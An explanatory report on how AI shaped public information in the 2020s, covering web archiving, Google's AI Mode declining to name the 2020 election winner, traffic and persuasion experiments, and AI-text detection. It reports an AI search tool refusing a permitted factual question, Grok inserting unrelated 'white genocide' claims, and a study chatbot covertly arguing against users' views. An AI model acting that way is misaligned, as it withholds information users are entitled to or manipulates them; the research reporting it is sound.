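# Preserving a record of how AI systems shaped public information in the 2020s

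## How are web pages saved, and where does AI enter public information?

Web archiving means keeping dated copies of web pages so that people can still read them after the originals change or vanish. The best-known web archive, the Wayback Machine, belongs to the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco that began saving pages in 1996. Historians use these archives, as they use bound newspapers, to find out what a government, a company or a news outlet told the public on a particular day.

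In the 2020s a growing share of what the public read came from language models. These programs have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, so they can write articles, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Some of their output ends up on ordinary web pages, but much of it appears on one person's screen and then disappears. Anyone who later wants to judge how AI changed news, search or political speech will need records of both kinds of output.

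### A saved page and a passing answer

The question of who won the 2020 US presidential election provides a good example of each. The University of North Texas's web archive has a copy of the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*, the government's official table of the vote. The address of this snapshot (one saved copy of a page, with the time at which a program made it) contains the date 18 December 2020 and the time 12:03:50. The page lists Joe Biden as the presumptive winner with 306 votes, but the line for the official result still reads "Winner: TBD", and the rows for twelve states, including California, New York and Florida, show no votes for either candidate. According to a note at the top, officials would post the results after Congress counted the votes on 6 January 2021.

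The National Archives has since updated the page to give the result as 306 to 232 and to add that violent unrest in and around the Capitol delayed certification until 3:44 a.m. on 7 January. Both versions were accurate when officials posted them, but only the snapshot shows what citizens could learn from the government before the outcome was formally settled.

Almost six years later, people put the same question to AI Mode, a version of Google Search in which the user converses with a language model. On 28 October 2026, six days before the US midterm elections, AI Mode did not name the 2020 winner to users in the United States. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, tried it and was referred to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while Gemini, Google's separate chatbot, named Biden. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds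 to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, describes screenshots posted by two writers. In one set, AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and, for 2020, recommended the commission's official results. The other set showed a differently worded referral for 2020 and a direct answer for 2024. The man who took it noted that his two queries were about a minute apart and differed by a single digit.

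Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, dates the first screenshot of AI Mode's answer about the 2020 election to a few minutes after 11:31 p.m. Eastern time on 27 October. By 6:35 p.m. the next day, AI Mode was naming Biden again. The answer lasted about nineteen hours that we know of, though it may have begun earlier. It never had its own page, and the public now has only screenshots of it and articles that quote them.

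Screenshots are easy to fake, and they leave out most of what a historian would want to know, such as where the user was and what they had asked before. Several newsrooms reproduced this refusal and Google acknowledged it, so it is beyond doubt, but its cause is unclear. Google said, in a statement Bickerton quotes, that its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones, and that there was a "technical gap" for 2020 and for the Senate races of 2022. Molloy thinks this may well be true, and guesses that the checking step broke and the system gave a referral instead. But Google did not explain why reporters who connected through Canada or Taiwan got a direct answer. In 2024, as The Decoder reported, neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would confirm Biden's victory, and Google described this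 as a general policy of avoiding election results. A historian would need dated answers from the years in between to tell whether the later refusal was left over from that policy or came from a new fault.

### Three routes from AI to the public

AI enters public information when it writes or edits published material, when it answers questions in search engines and chatbots, and when people use it to make political messages, images, audio and video.

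Published material is the easiest of these to save. When a newsroom, company or government office uses a language model to draft, translate or shorten something and then publishes it, an archive can copy the page like any other. The fact that a model was used is often lost, because the text need not reveal it. Some publishers add a label. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes Google's plans for helping voters, and the page has an audio version above the text with a notice that Google AI generated it. An archive that saved the text but not the audio would lose the only part of the page with such a label.

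Answers to questions are harder to save. They begin with a prompt, the text that a user or researcher gives to an AI system. Google receives an estimated 14 billion queries a day, according to *Google Search*, a July 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families. For some queries, Google shows an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results that users can scroll past but cannot turn off. Common Sense Media's own survey found that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers that appear in search results. Governments also run chatbots. In September, Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the US government's America.gov chatbot had answered some users' questions and refused others'.

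Saving the web pages behind an AI Overview may not preserve the substance of the Overview, because the model selects and combines material and can make an error that is in none of its sources. A Bavarian court's reasoning in June 2026 supports this point, although the case concerned liability for false claims rather than archiving. According to ASIS International, the judges found that Google's summaries go beyond a list of links and make "independent, new, and substantive statements" for which Google is responsible.

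Political material is the most scattered. A campaign can have a model write a hundred versions of one appeal, each for a different group of voters, and anyone with the right software can imitate a candidate's voice or make a video of an event that never took place. Some of this appears on public pages, but the rest goes out as paid advertising, text messages, phone calls or posts in closed groups, and the only copies may be with the sender, the platform and the people who received it.

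These routes overlap. A chatbot may summarise an article that another model wrote, and a campaign may circulate a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The refusal of October 2026 is on record because of such an overlap. Users took screenshots of a search answer, and journalists wrote articles based on them, which an archive can save because they are fixed pages.

### How a crawler saves a page

Archivists start saving web pages from a list of addresses, which they call seeds. For example, the End of Term Web Archive, which saves US government websites at the end of each presidential term, publishes its seeds and lets the public nominate sites. For the 2024 round, the Internet Archive took on a comprehensive crawl of everything on the list, and the partners planned narrower crawls of the sites they considered most important. According to the National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term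 Web Archive Initiative* (2024), the partners include the Library of Congress, Stanford University and the University of North Texas, and they have collected over 500 terabytes since 2004.

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. It takes the first address and sends the server the same kind of request a browser sends when somebody clicks a link. The server's response starts with a status code (200 if the request succeeded, 404 if the server has no such page), followed by some lines of technical description and then the content, usually in HTML, the code that gives a page its text and structure.

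The crawler then writes the response into a WARC (Web ARChive) file. WARC is the standard format for web archives, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes it as ISO 28500. One file holds many records. Each record starts with a short header that gives the address, the date and time of capture, and the length of the content that follows. The content is the server's response, including technical lines that readers of the page never see. Crawlers commonly add a checksum, a short code calculated from the content, so that archivists can later detect damage.

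Next the crawler searches the HTML for links. Some lead to the images, style sheets and scripts the page needs to display properly. Others lead to further pages, which join the queue if they fall within the limits the archivists have set, such as federal government sites only. Then the crawler takes the next address and begins again. Many modern pages arrive nearly empty, and scripts fill them in once they reach the browser. For these, archivists use tools that load the page in a real browser and record everything the browser receives. Webrecorder (2025) used its own tool of this kind, Browsertrix, to save government sites for the End of Term project.

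To replay a saved page, a reader enters its address and picks a date. The replay software uses the archive's index of addresses and times to find the record, changes the links so that images and further pages also come from the archive, and sends the stored response to the reader's browser. Gold reports in *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved* that the Wayback Machine keeps a page's code rather than just a picture of it, so that the page can work again after its server has gone. After the White House ordered the removal of large numbers of government pages in January 2025, journalists used archived copies to work out what had changed.

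The date in an archived page's address may not match the date of its content. If an archive has no copy from the requested day, replay software commonly shows the nearest one. That probably explains why a copy of the National Archives' *Electoral College* page in the North Texas collection has February 2017 in its address but text about certificates from the 2020 election. A replayed page can also combine text from one day with an image from another, because the crawler fetched them at different times. Comparing the date with the content is a sensible check. The snapshot of the results table passes, since it includes votes that electors cast on 14 December 2020 and refers to 6 January as a future date.

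The Wayback Machine passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, reports that the Wayback Machine saves 800 million pages a day, and that all the Archive's collections, which also include books, films and sound recordings, hold over 210 petabytes (210 million gigabytes) of unique data. The first trillion pages took 29 years, and at the present rate the second would take less than three and a half. These totals presumably include many repeat copies of pages at the same addresses.

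The collection is large but neither complete nor neutral, because people choose the seeds, the limits and how often the crawler returns, and money and technology restrict those choices. Bingham, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *A Highly transformative age for web archives*, therefore describe web archives as having "an inherent subjectivity".

Website owners also influence which pages are saved. A site can publish a small text file, robots.txt, that tells all crawlers, or only those the owner names, which pages not to visit. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the idea in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, so an owner who wants to enforce the rules has to set up the server to turn crawlers away. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing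 It Is* (2026) reports that several large news organisations now limit or block the Wayback Machine, largely because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it.

### Where the method fails

Crawling works well for pages like the National Archives' table, which has a stable address, is open to the public and looks the same to everyone. Much of what people read in the 2020s lacks at least one of these properties.

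When a page requires a login, a crawler without an account receives the login form, and the archive saves that instead of the page. Many paywalls have the same effect. An archivist can give the crawler an account, but may then collect things that people wrote for their friends. Documenting the Now began by archiving social media after the shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Bingham and colleagues mention that the project had to work out rules on consent and privacy.

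A personalised feed, such as the opening screen of a social network, has an address, but the server fills it differently for each account, and differently again an hour later. A crawler with its own account records that account's feed, which no actual voter ever saw. One alternative is to collect the posts themselves through an API, a channel through which a program can request data or answers from a service. Ina, the French national audiovisual institute, preserved 20 million tweets about the Paris attacks of November 2015. But Bingham and colleagues list the closure of APIs among the difficulties that web archives now face. Even a full set of posts would not show exposure, meaning how many people saw an item, who they were and how often they saw it. A snapshot in a WARC file is evidence that a server sent out certain content at a certain time, but it does not record how many people read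 it.

AI answers pose a more basic problem, because they do not exist until somebody asks. A crawler finds pages by following links, and no link leads to an unwritten answer. It can save a chatbot's web page, but the chat window will not produce answers on replay because the model was never part of the page. Sometimes even a query produces no answer to save. When Google's AI summaries appear is the first of four research questions in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The paper is an audit, a study that sends chosen inputs to a system from outside and records what comes back.

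Archivists can put questions to AI systems themselves, but the answers depend on more than the question. During the October episode, Molloy notes, the technology site Ars Technica got straight answers from AI Mode through connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, and a reporter in Britain got Biden's name until she switched her connection to the United States. The service also changes without notice. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI systems answer voters' questions, encountered such a change when Google's AI replaced its written summaries with bare lists of links on or around 2 February 2026, apparently more often for elections than for other subjects. An answer can also disappear within days of a complaint. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that in January 2026 Google removed the AI Overviews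 for two queries about the normal range of liver tests, after The Guardian had found some of Google's health summaries misleading.

Internet Archive staff now write hundreds of prompts a day based on the news, Gold reports, and record both the prompts and the answers. Such a collection can include the refusal of October 2026 only if somebody asked about the 2020 election from an American connection during those roughly nineteen hours.

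## What evidence would show that AI changed what people read and believed?

An assessment needs six kinds of evidence to show that AI changed what people read or believed: the item itself, its origin, its exposure, the version of the system that made or ranked it, people's response to it, and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. If AI Mode declined to name the winner of the 2020 election in response to one of the Internet Archive's daily prompts, historians would have proof that the system gave this answer to one request at one moment, but they would not know how many voters received it or whether it led anyone to doubt the result.

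### What fails when evidence is missing

Evidence includes the text, image or recording as people received it. If nobody saved it, any claim about what the system showed people is open to dispute, and asking the system again later is a poor substitute. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that when a query produced an AI Overview on two different dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

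A record of origin shows who or what made an item, and on whose instructions. A false article about a candidate may do the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it, but without a record of its origin, nobody can attribute that harm to AI.

The version matters because companies keep changing their systems. They replace the model, alter the rules for when an answer appears, or rewrite the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, which users usually can't see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone attributing such a change to the company has to rule out other causes, such as chance or users asking different questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews varied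 more than ordinary search results between two runs of the same query.

Claims about reach need evidence of exposure, meaning how many people saw an answer, because a shocking answer may have had three readers or three million. Claims about response, meaning what people did or thought afterwards, need evidence of the particular response claimed. A log of clicks can show that people stopped visiting a newspaper's site, but not that they changed their minds about an election. Claims about cause also need a comparison, because a news site may lose readers after an AI product arrives only because an election has ended.

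### Pages, views and influence

Counting pages is the simplest of these measurements, but it is also the easiest to misread because it doesn't measure how often people view each page. Suppose that 25% of web pages contain AI-generated text, which is close to a current estimate, and that each gets a tenth as many views as any other page, which is an invented figure. Out of 100 pages, if the 75 without AI-generated text get ten views each, they get 750 in total, and the other 25 get one each. The pages with AI-generated text then receive 25 of 775 views, or about 3.2%.

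If a quarter of pages contained AI-generated text and each got three times the views of a page without it, those pages would receive half of all views. In general, if a share *p* of pages contains AI-generated text and each gets *r* times the views of a page without it, their share of views is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). Researchers can use a web archive to help estimate *p*, but they need traffic records to estimate *r*.

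Article views are also an incomplete measure of what people read, because AI can deliver the content of an article to someone who never opens it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in October and November 2024. Everyone who searched the newspaper's site got a list of articles, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. The researchers then calculated the share of readers who had encountered at least one of the most widely read topics. The share was 36.9% in the group without AI answers and 35.1% in the group with them when the researchers counted only opened articles. The second figure rose to 55.4% when they also counted the AI answers.

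That figure counts an answer as read if it appeared on the screen, and the researchers inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited rather than from its wording, so the figure may be too high. But a newspaper that kept only its article logs would have no evidence that AI had delivered any of this information.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Publishers complain that AI Overviews take readers away from them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) compared searches with and without an Overview, using a month of browsing data from a representative panel of 900 Americans. People clicked less when there was an Overview, and they clicked on its cited sources in only about 1% of visits. This does not show that Overviews caused the difference, because Google shows them for some kinds of question more than others. People who ask those questions may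 want only a quick fact, and might have clicked less anyway. The study adjusted for several features of the queries, but it could not adjust for people's reasons for searching, which the data did not include.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) decided at random who would see Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. For 396 participants, the extension only recorded what they did. For another 374, it also removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed it that the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory. In the two main groups, over 95% of people said after the two-week trial that they had noticed no change or were unsure.

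The extension recorded which searches triggered an Overview, even when it hid the Overview, so the researchers could compare those searches across groups. The two main groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of these triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose Overview was hidden. With the Overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it, a relative increase of 33%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the groups clicked almost equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a revised version of the paper from June 2026 puts the two effects at 39.8% and 34.5%.

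These percentages apply only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches, the averages were 0.52 and 0.64 clicks, a reduction of about 19%. Among people who saw Overviews as usual, searches with one drew about 40% fewer clicks than searches without. This naive comparison would have been nearly right, but there was no way to know that without the experiment.

Almost the whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, which cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference. Agarwal and Sen point out that Google does not choose the position at random, so the kinds of question people searched for may explain part of this difference. The finding still gives archivists a reason to save the layout of a results page as well as the text of the Overview.

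The experiment depended on a log of each search, including the results, the Overview and its position, and every click and scroll. Nobody can now make such a log for 2024. The participants used desktop computers and were active enough online to qualify, so they may not resemble people who search on a phone. They also had more than a year and a half to get used to Overviews, so removing Overviews in 2026 may not show the effect of introducing them.

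### Wikipedia before and after

To study the arrival of AI, researchers have to rely on records kept at the time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes traffic figures for each article in each language. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used these figures to estimate how many readers the English edition had lost because of AI Overviews.

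Difference-in-differences takes the change in a group that a new feature reached and subtracts the change over the same period in a group it did not reach. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a seasonal dip. The result is reliable only to the extent that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature.

The method also needs exact dates. Google began testing Overviews on some American searches on 22 March 2024, gave them to all users in the United States in mid-May, and extended them to six more countries, including India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil, on 15 August. So between March and August many readers of English Wikipedia were seeing Overviews, while few readers of the Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese editions were. The evidence for these dates is on web pages that may vanish. The paper cites the announcement of the August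 expansion through a shortened address, which will stop working if the shortening service closes.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in those four languages and estimated the loss at about 15%. In its published averages, English articles fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242, while the comparison articles lost about 21. The estimate comes from dividing the difference, 221 views, by the English starting figure. But the comparison articles started with only about 160 views a day, so they had few to lose. In percentages, the English articles fell by about 17% and the comparison articles by about 13%, which works out to a relative loss of only about 4%.

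The current version, from October 2026, estimates proportional changes instead. It counts only visits from search engines, uses May 2024 as the starting date, and compares English with German and French, using roughly half a million articles for each pair. English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

A further comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gives a fall of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a different sort of audience. That seems right, and 5% is the better estimate because the German and French comparisons agree. But the estimates differ threefold depending on the comparison language, so any of these percentages should be quoted with the comparison that produced it.

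A loss of about 5% is consistent with the 38% in the browser experiment because Agarwal and Sen looked only at searches that triggered an Overview. The Wikipedia figure covers all search visits to the English edition, including those from readers outside the United States and from searches that had no Overview. Wikimedia has no record of which visits followed an Overview, so researchers would need a log of when Google displayed Overviews, and for which queries, to calculate the effect for those searches alone.

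### From reading to believing

Unlike these two traffic studies, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured people's attitudes to the subjects they read about, in an experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw an invented page of twelve search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, all matters of both health and public policy. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the same results with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

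Participants then rated the subject on a six-point scale. Those who had seen a favourable summary rated it 0.38 points higher than the control group did, and those who had seen an unfavourable one rated it 0.40 points lower. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Unfavourable summaries also moved views on related policies, such as restrictions on the sale of raw milk, by 0.34 points, but favourable ones had no clear effect on those views.

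This is good evidence that a one-sided summary can shift opinion even when the results beneath it are balanced. It is weaker evidence about Google, whose Overviews may be less one-sided. Participants also could not click on anything or choose the question, and they answered the survey immediately afterwards.

Other experiments find effects on more directly political subjects. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's writing influences opinions even when nobody has asked it to persuade. According to the press release *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read GPT-4o's or Wikipedia's summaries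 of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that even accurate summaries could influence opinions, though he calls the effects "modest".

All of these researchers showed people text that they might never come across in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and at the end some people in this group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

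The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034. When the researchers treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote, the conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert argument shifted it by 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Because Velez and colleagues ran the chatbot, they could check its logs to see why the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had discussed anything with the chatbot that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Low exposure explains only part of the difference. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, their average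 effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark presumably persuades less than a whole argument, and the survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. A historian who found only the hidden instructions could easily conclude that a propaganda campaign had worked.

### What historians and policymakers need

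Historians want originals in context. For an AI answer, that means the exact words, the question, the page around them and some idea of what else people were reading that day. They also want a record of who made a copy, who has held it since and whether anyone has altered it. With these, one item can be valuable even if nobody knows how typical it was. The snapshot of the National Archives' election results is useful in this way.

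Policymakers need timely evidence about what is typical. By April 2026, British competition authorities had already suggested that publishers should be able to opt out of AI summaries, while Agarwal and Sen's paper was still a preliminary draft. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that evidence about how people use chatbots, and how chatbots affect their political beliefs, is scarce. Even the measured frequency of AI Overviews depends on the sample of searches. They appeared for 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 51.5% of a set of real users' queries that Grossman and colleagues submitted, and 13.7% of the trending queries in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. A regulator who took any one of these figures as the rate for all Google searches could be badly wrong.

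Policymakers should use the Wikipedia study's current estimate of about 5%, but historians also need the superseded estimate of 15%, because other people had already relied on it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cited the 15% figure at a conference in mid-October 2026, about two weeks before the revision appeared.

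## Can later readers tell what a machine wrote or made?

Later readers can estimate how much of a large collection of web pages contains AI-generated text, but they can rarely prove that a language model wrote a particular page. Plain text has no signature, so the wording is the only evidence unless the writer or publisher kept a record. Images, audio and video can have provenance data, which is information in or attached to a file about who made it and how, but much of this data is lost when someone uploads the file.

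In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review days after giving the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial AI detector flagged nearly all of the text. The author denies having used AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5.1 million web pages, mentioned the case while it was still open.

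### From flagged pages to an estimate

A detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Developers train some detectors on texts of known origin. Other detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to produce likelier words than people do. All detectors miss some AI-generated text and flag some text that people wrote. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it does not flag.

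Researchers who know both rates can correct the share of pages that a detector flags:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If it flags 30% of pages, the true share containing AI-generated text is 29.4%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If it flags 8%, the true share is only 3.5%. In that case, out of 1,000 pages, it correctly flags about 32 of the 35 that contain AI-generated text and wrongly flags about 48 of the 965 that people wrote, so most of the flagged pages are false alarms.

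When AI-generated text is rare, a small mistake about specificity also has a large effect on the estimate. If the real specificity were 93%, the same 8% flag rate would mean that 1.2% of pages were AI-generated. This matters most for the first years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and for places where AI-generated text is still uncommon, such as government websites.

### Five million pages from Common Crawl

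Visokay and colleagues took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan for anyone to download. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) puts the collection at over 300 billion pages. Each scan comes with a full index, so researchers can draw a random sample and know each page's chance of being selected. AI companies also train language models on this material.

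Common Crawl leaves out anything behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks its crawler, which excludes many social networks and some news publishers. Sites with paywalls are probably under-represented, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Visokay and colleagues also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. That left 58% of the archive's pages. Their results therefore apply to longer texts on the open web, not to social media posts or separate comments and reviews.

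The researchers used all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. In each crawl, they divided websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher if other high-scoring sites link to it. They took every site in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then drew pages at random from each site. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the best-connected sites, which are a tiny part of the web. Afterwards they weighted the results to match the actual number of pages in each tier, language, length and type of web address.

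Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram, a free Pangram Labs model trained on labelled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable the text is, scored only pages with some English.

### Why the estimate needs pages from before 2022

The researchers measured how often the detectors flagged human writing by running them on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little AI-generated text. They could treat almost every flag on those pages as an error.

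The errors were much more common than in standard tests. The researchers had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written English texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, so page templates, rather than the writing, may have triggered them. Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This supports the view that Open Pangram's flags were errors.

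To measure how much AI-generated text the detectors miss, the researchers needed texts they knew had come from language models, because old pages cannot show this. On one large English test collection, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the fully AI-generated texts. In other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36%.

After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated text, including text that a model had only edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

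The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, a few hundred domains that include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least central. The two lowest tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, held about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. The share was 29.5% for .com addresses but about 6% for .gov and .edu. Well-linked sites may also have more readers, but PageRank counts links rather than views.

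The researchers' 95% range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. No recent crawl is known to be free of AI-generated text, so a rise in flags after 2021 could mean more AI-generated text or more false alarms. In their main model, the researchers assume that the detectors' accuracy changed once and then stayed the same. When they let it change gradually in a trial on part of the data, the estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

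Binoculars also provided only a limited independent check. According to the model, the detector could hardly distinguish AI-generated from human text on real web pages, and in the latest crawls it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% figure therefore depends mainly on one detector. The differences between tiers are more reliable because they appeared in every version of the full model that the researchers tried.

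### New pages and the whole web

Other studies' figures range from 10% to 50%, largely because the studies count different pages. The Pew study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Wayback Machine and used the oldest snapshot of each. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covered only English articles and list-style articles with a publication date.

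| Study | What it counted | Period | Share with AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
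| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |

All of these figures include some text that AI only edited or helped write, though Graphite's is meant to cover articles that are mainly AI-generated.

The share of all pages that contain AI-generated text is lower than the share of new pages that do, because the web still contains a lot of older writing. If a website has 900 pages from before 2022 and adds 100, of which 35 contain AI-generated text, the share is 35% of the new pages but 3.5% of the whole site. A historian who wants to know how writing changed in 2025 needs the share of new pages, while the share of all pages is more useful for judging what a search engine had to choose from.

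The pages are hard to date. Only 10–15% of the pages in each Pew sample had a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random selection. Dolezal and colleagues used the date when the Wayback Machine first saved a page, which may be long after it was published. Graphite required each page to have both a date and code that identifies it as an article. Websites often add this code to help search engines, so the sample may favour sites that produce articles to attract traffic.

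Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 32.8% of English pages, while Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found it on 10%. Differences in the pages' age do not explain the gap. Pew did not correct for text that its detector missed, and it did not exclude short pages in the same way. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English pages, including those they left out. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but 10% is below it, so part of the gap is still unexplained.

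The studies also disagree about the recent trend. Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was rising faster than before. A steady flow of AI-generated articles would raise the share of all pages, but would not by itself make it rise faster. AI use on other kinds of page may have caught up with its use in articles, or website owners may have used AI to rewrite old pages.

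Pew and Dolezal and colleagues both found 35%, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both used detectors from Pangram Labs. The figures also cover different periods, one including pages from more than three years and the other only new pages in 2025. Graphite's study is a useful check because it averaged results from three companies' detectors, which all showed a similar trend.

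Dolezal and colleagues also tested how AI text might be affecting the web. As its share grew from month to month, the pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. They found no significant rise in false claims, although about three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought AI was making factual errors more common. Many other things changed over the same months, so the study cannot show that AI caused either change.

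### AI in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) applied a Pangram detector to 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest average detector score. The detector flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

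The researchers cite tests in which Pangram wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of human writing. Graphite found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8% of web articles dated before ChatGPT and missed 1.4% of new AI-generated articles. Putting Graphite's figures into the correction formula would reduce the newspaper estimate from 9.1% to about 7.5%, and the estimate for large newspapers to zero. That correction is probably too large. Pangram flagged only 0.7% of recent news articles at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, so its false-positive rate on their reporting cannot be as high as 1.8%.

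The detector flagged opinion pieces in those three newspapers much more often, at a rate of 4.5%. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guests, including senators and governors, so this is also evidence about political speech. The detector cannot show whether a politician had AI write an argument or polish a finished draft.

Russell and colleagues hand-checked 200 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, and only seven disclosed it. They released links to the articles but not the full texts. If those links stop working and no archive has copies, nobody will be able to retest the articles with a better detector.

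### Marks on images, audio and video

Makers of images, audio and video can record a file's origin when they create it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) presents the standard as a way to tell what a camera or microphone captured from what AI made or altered.

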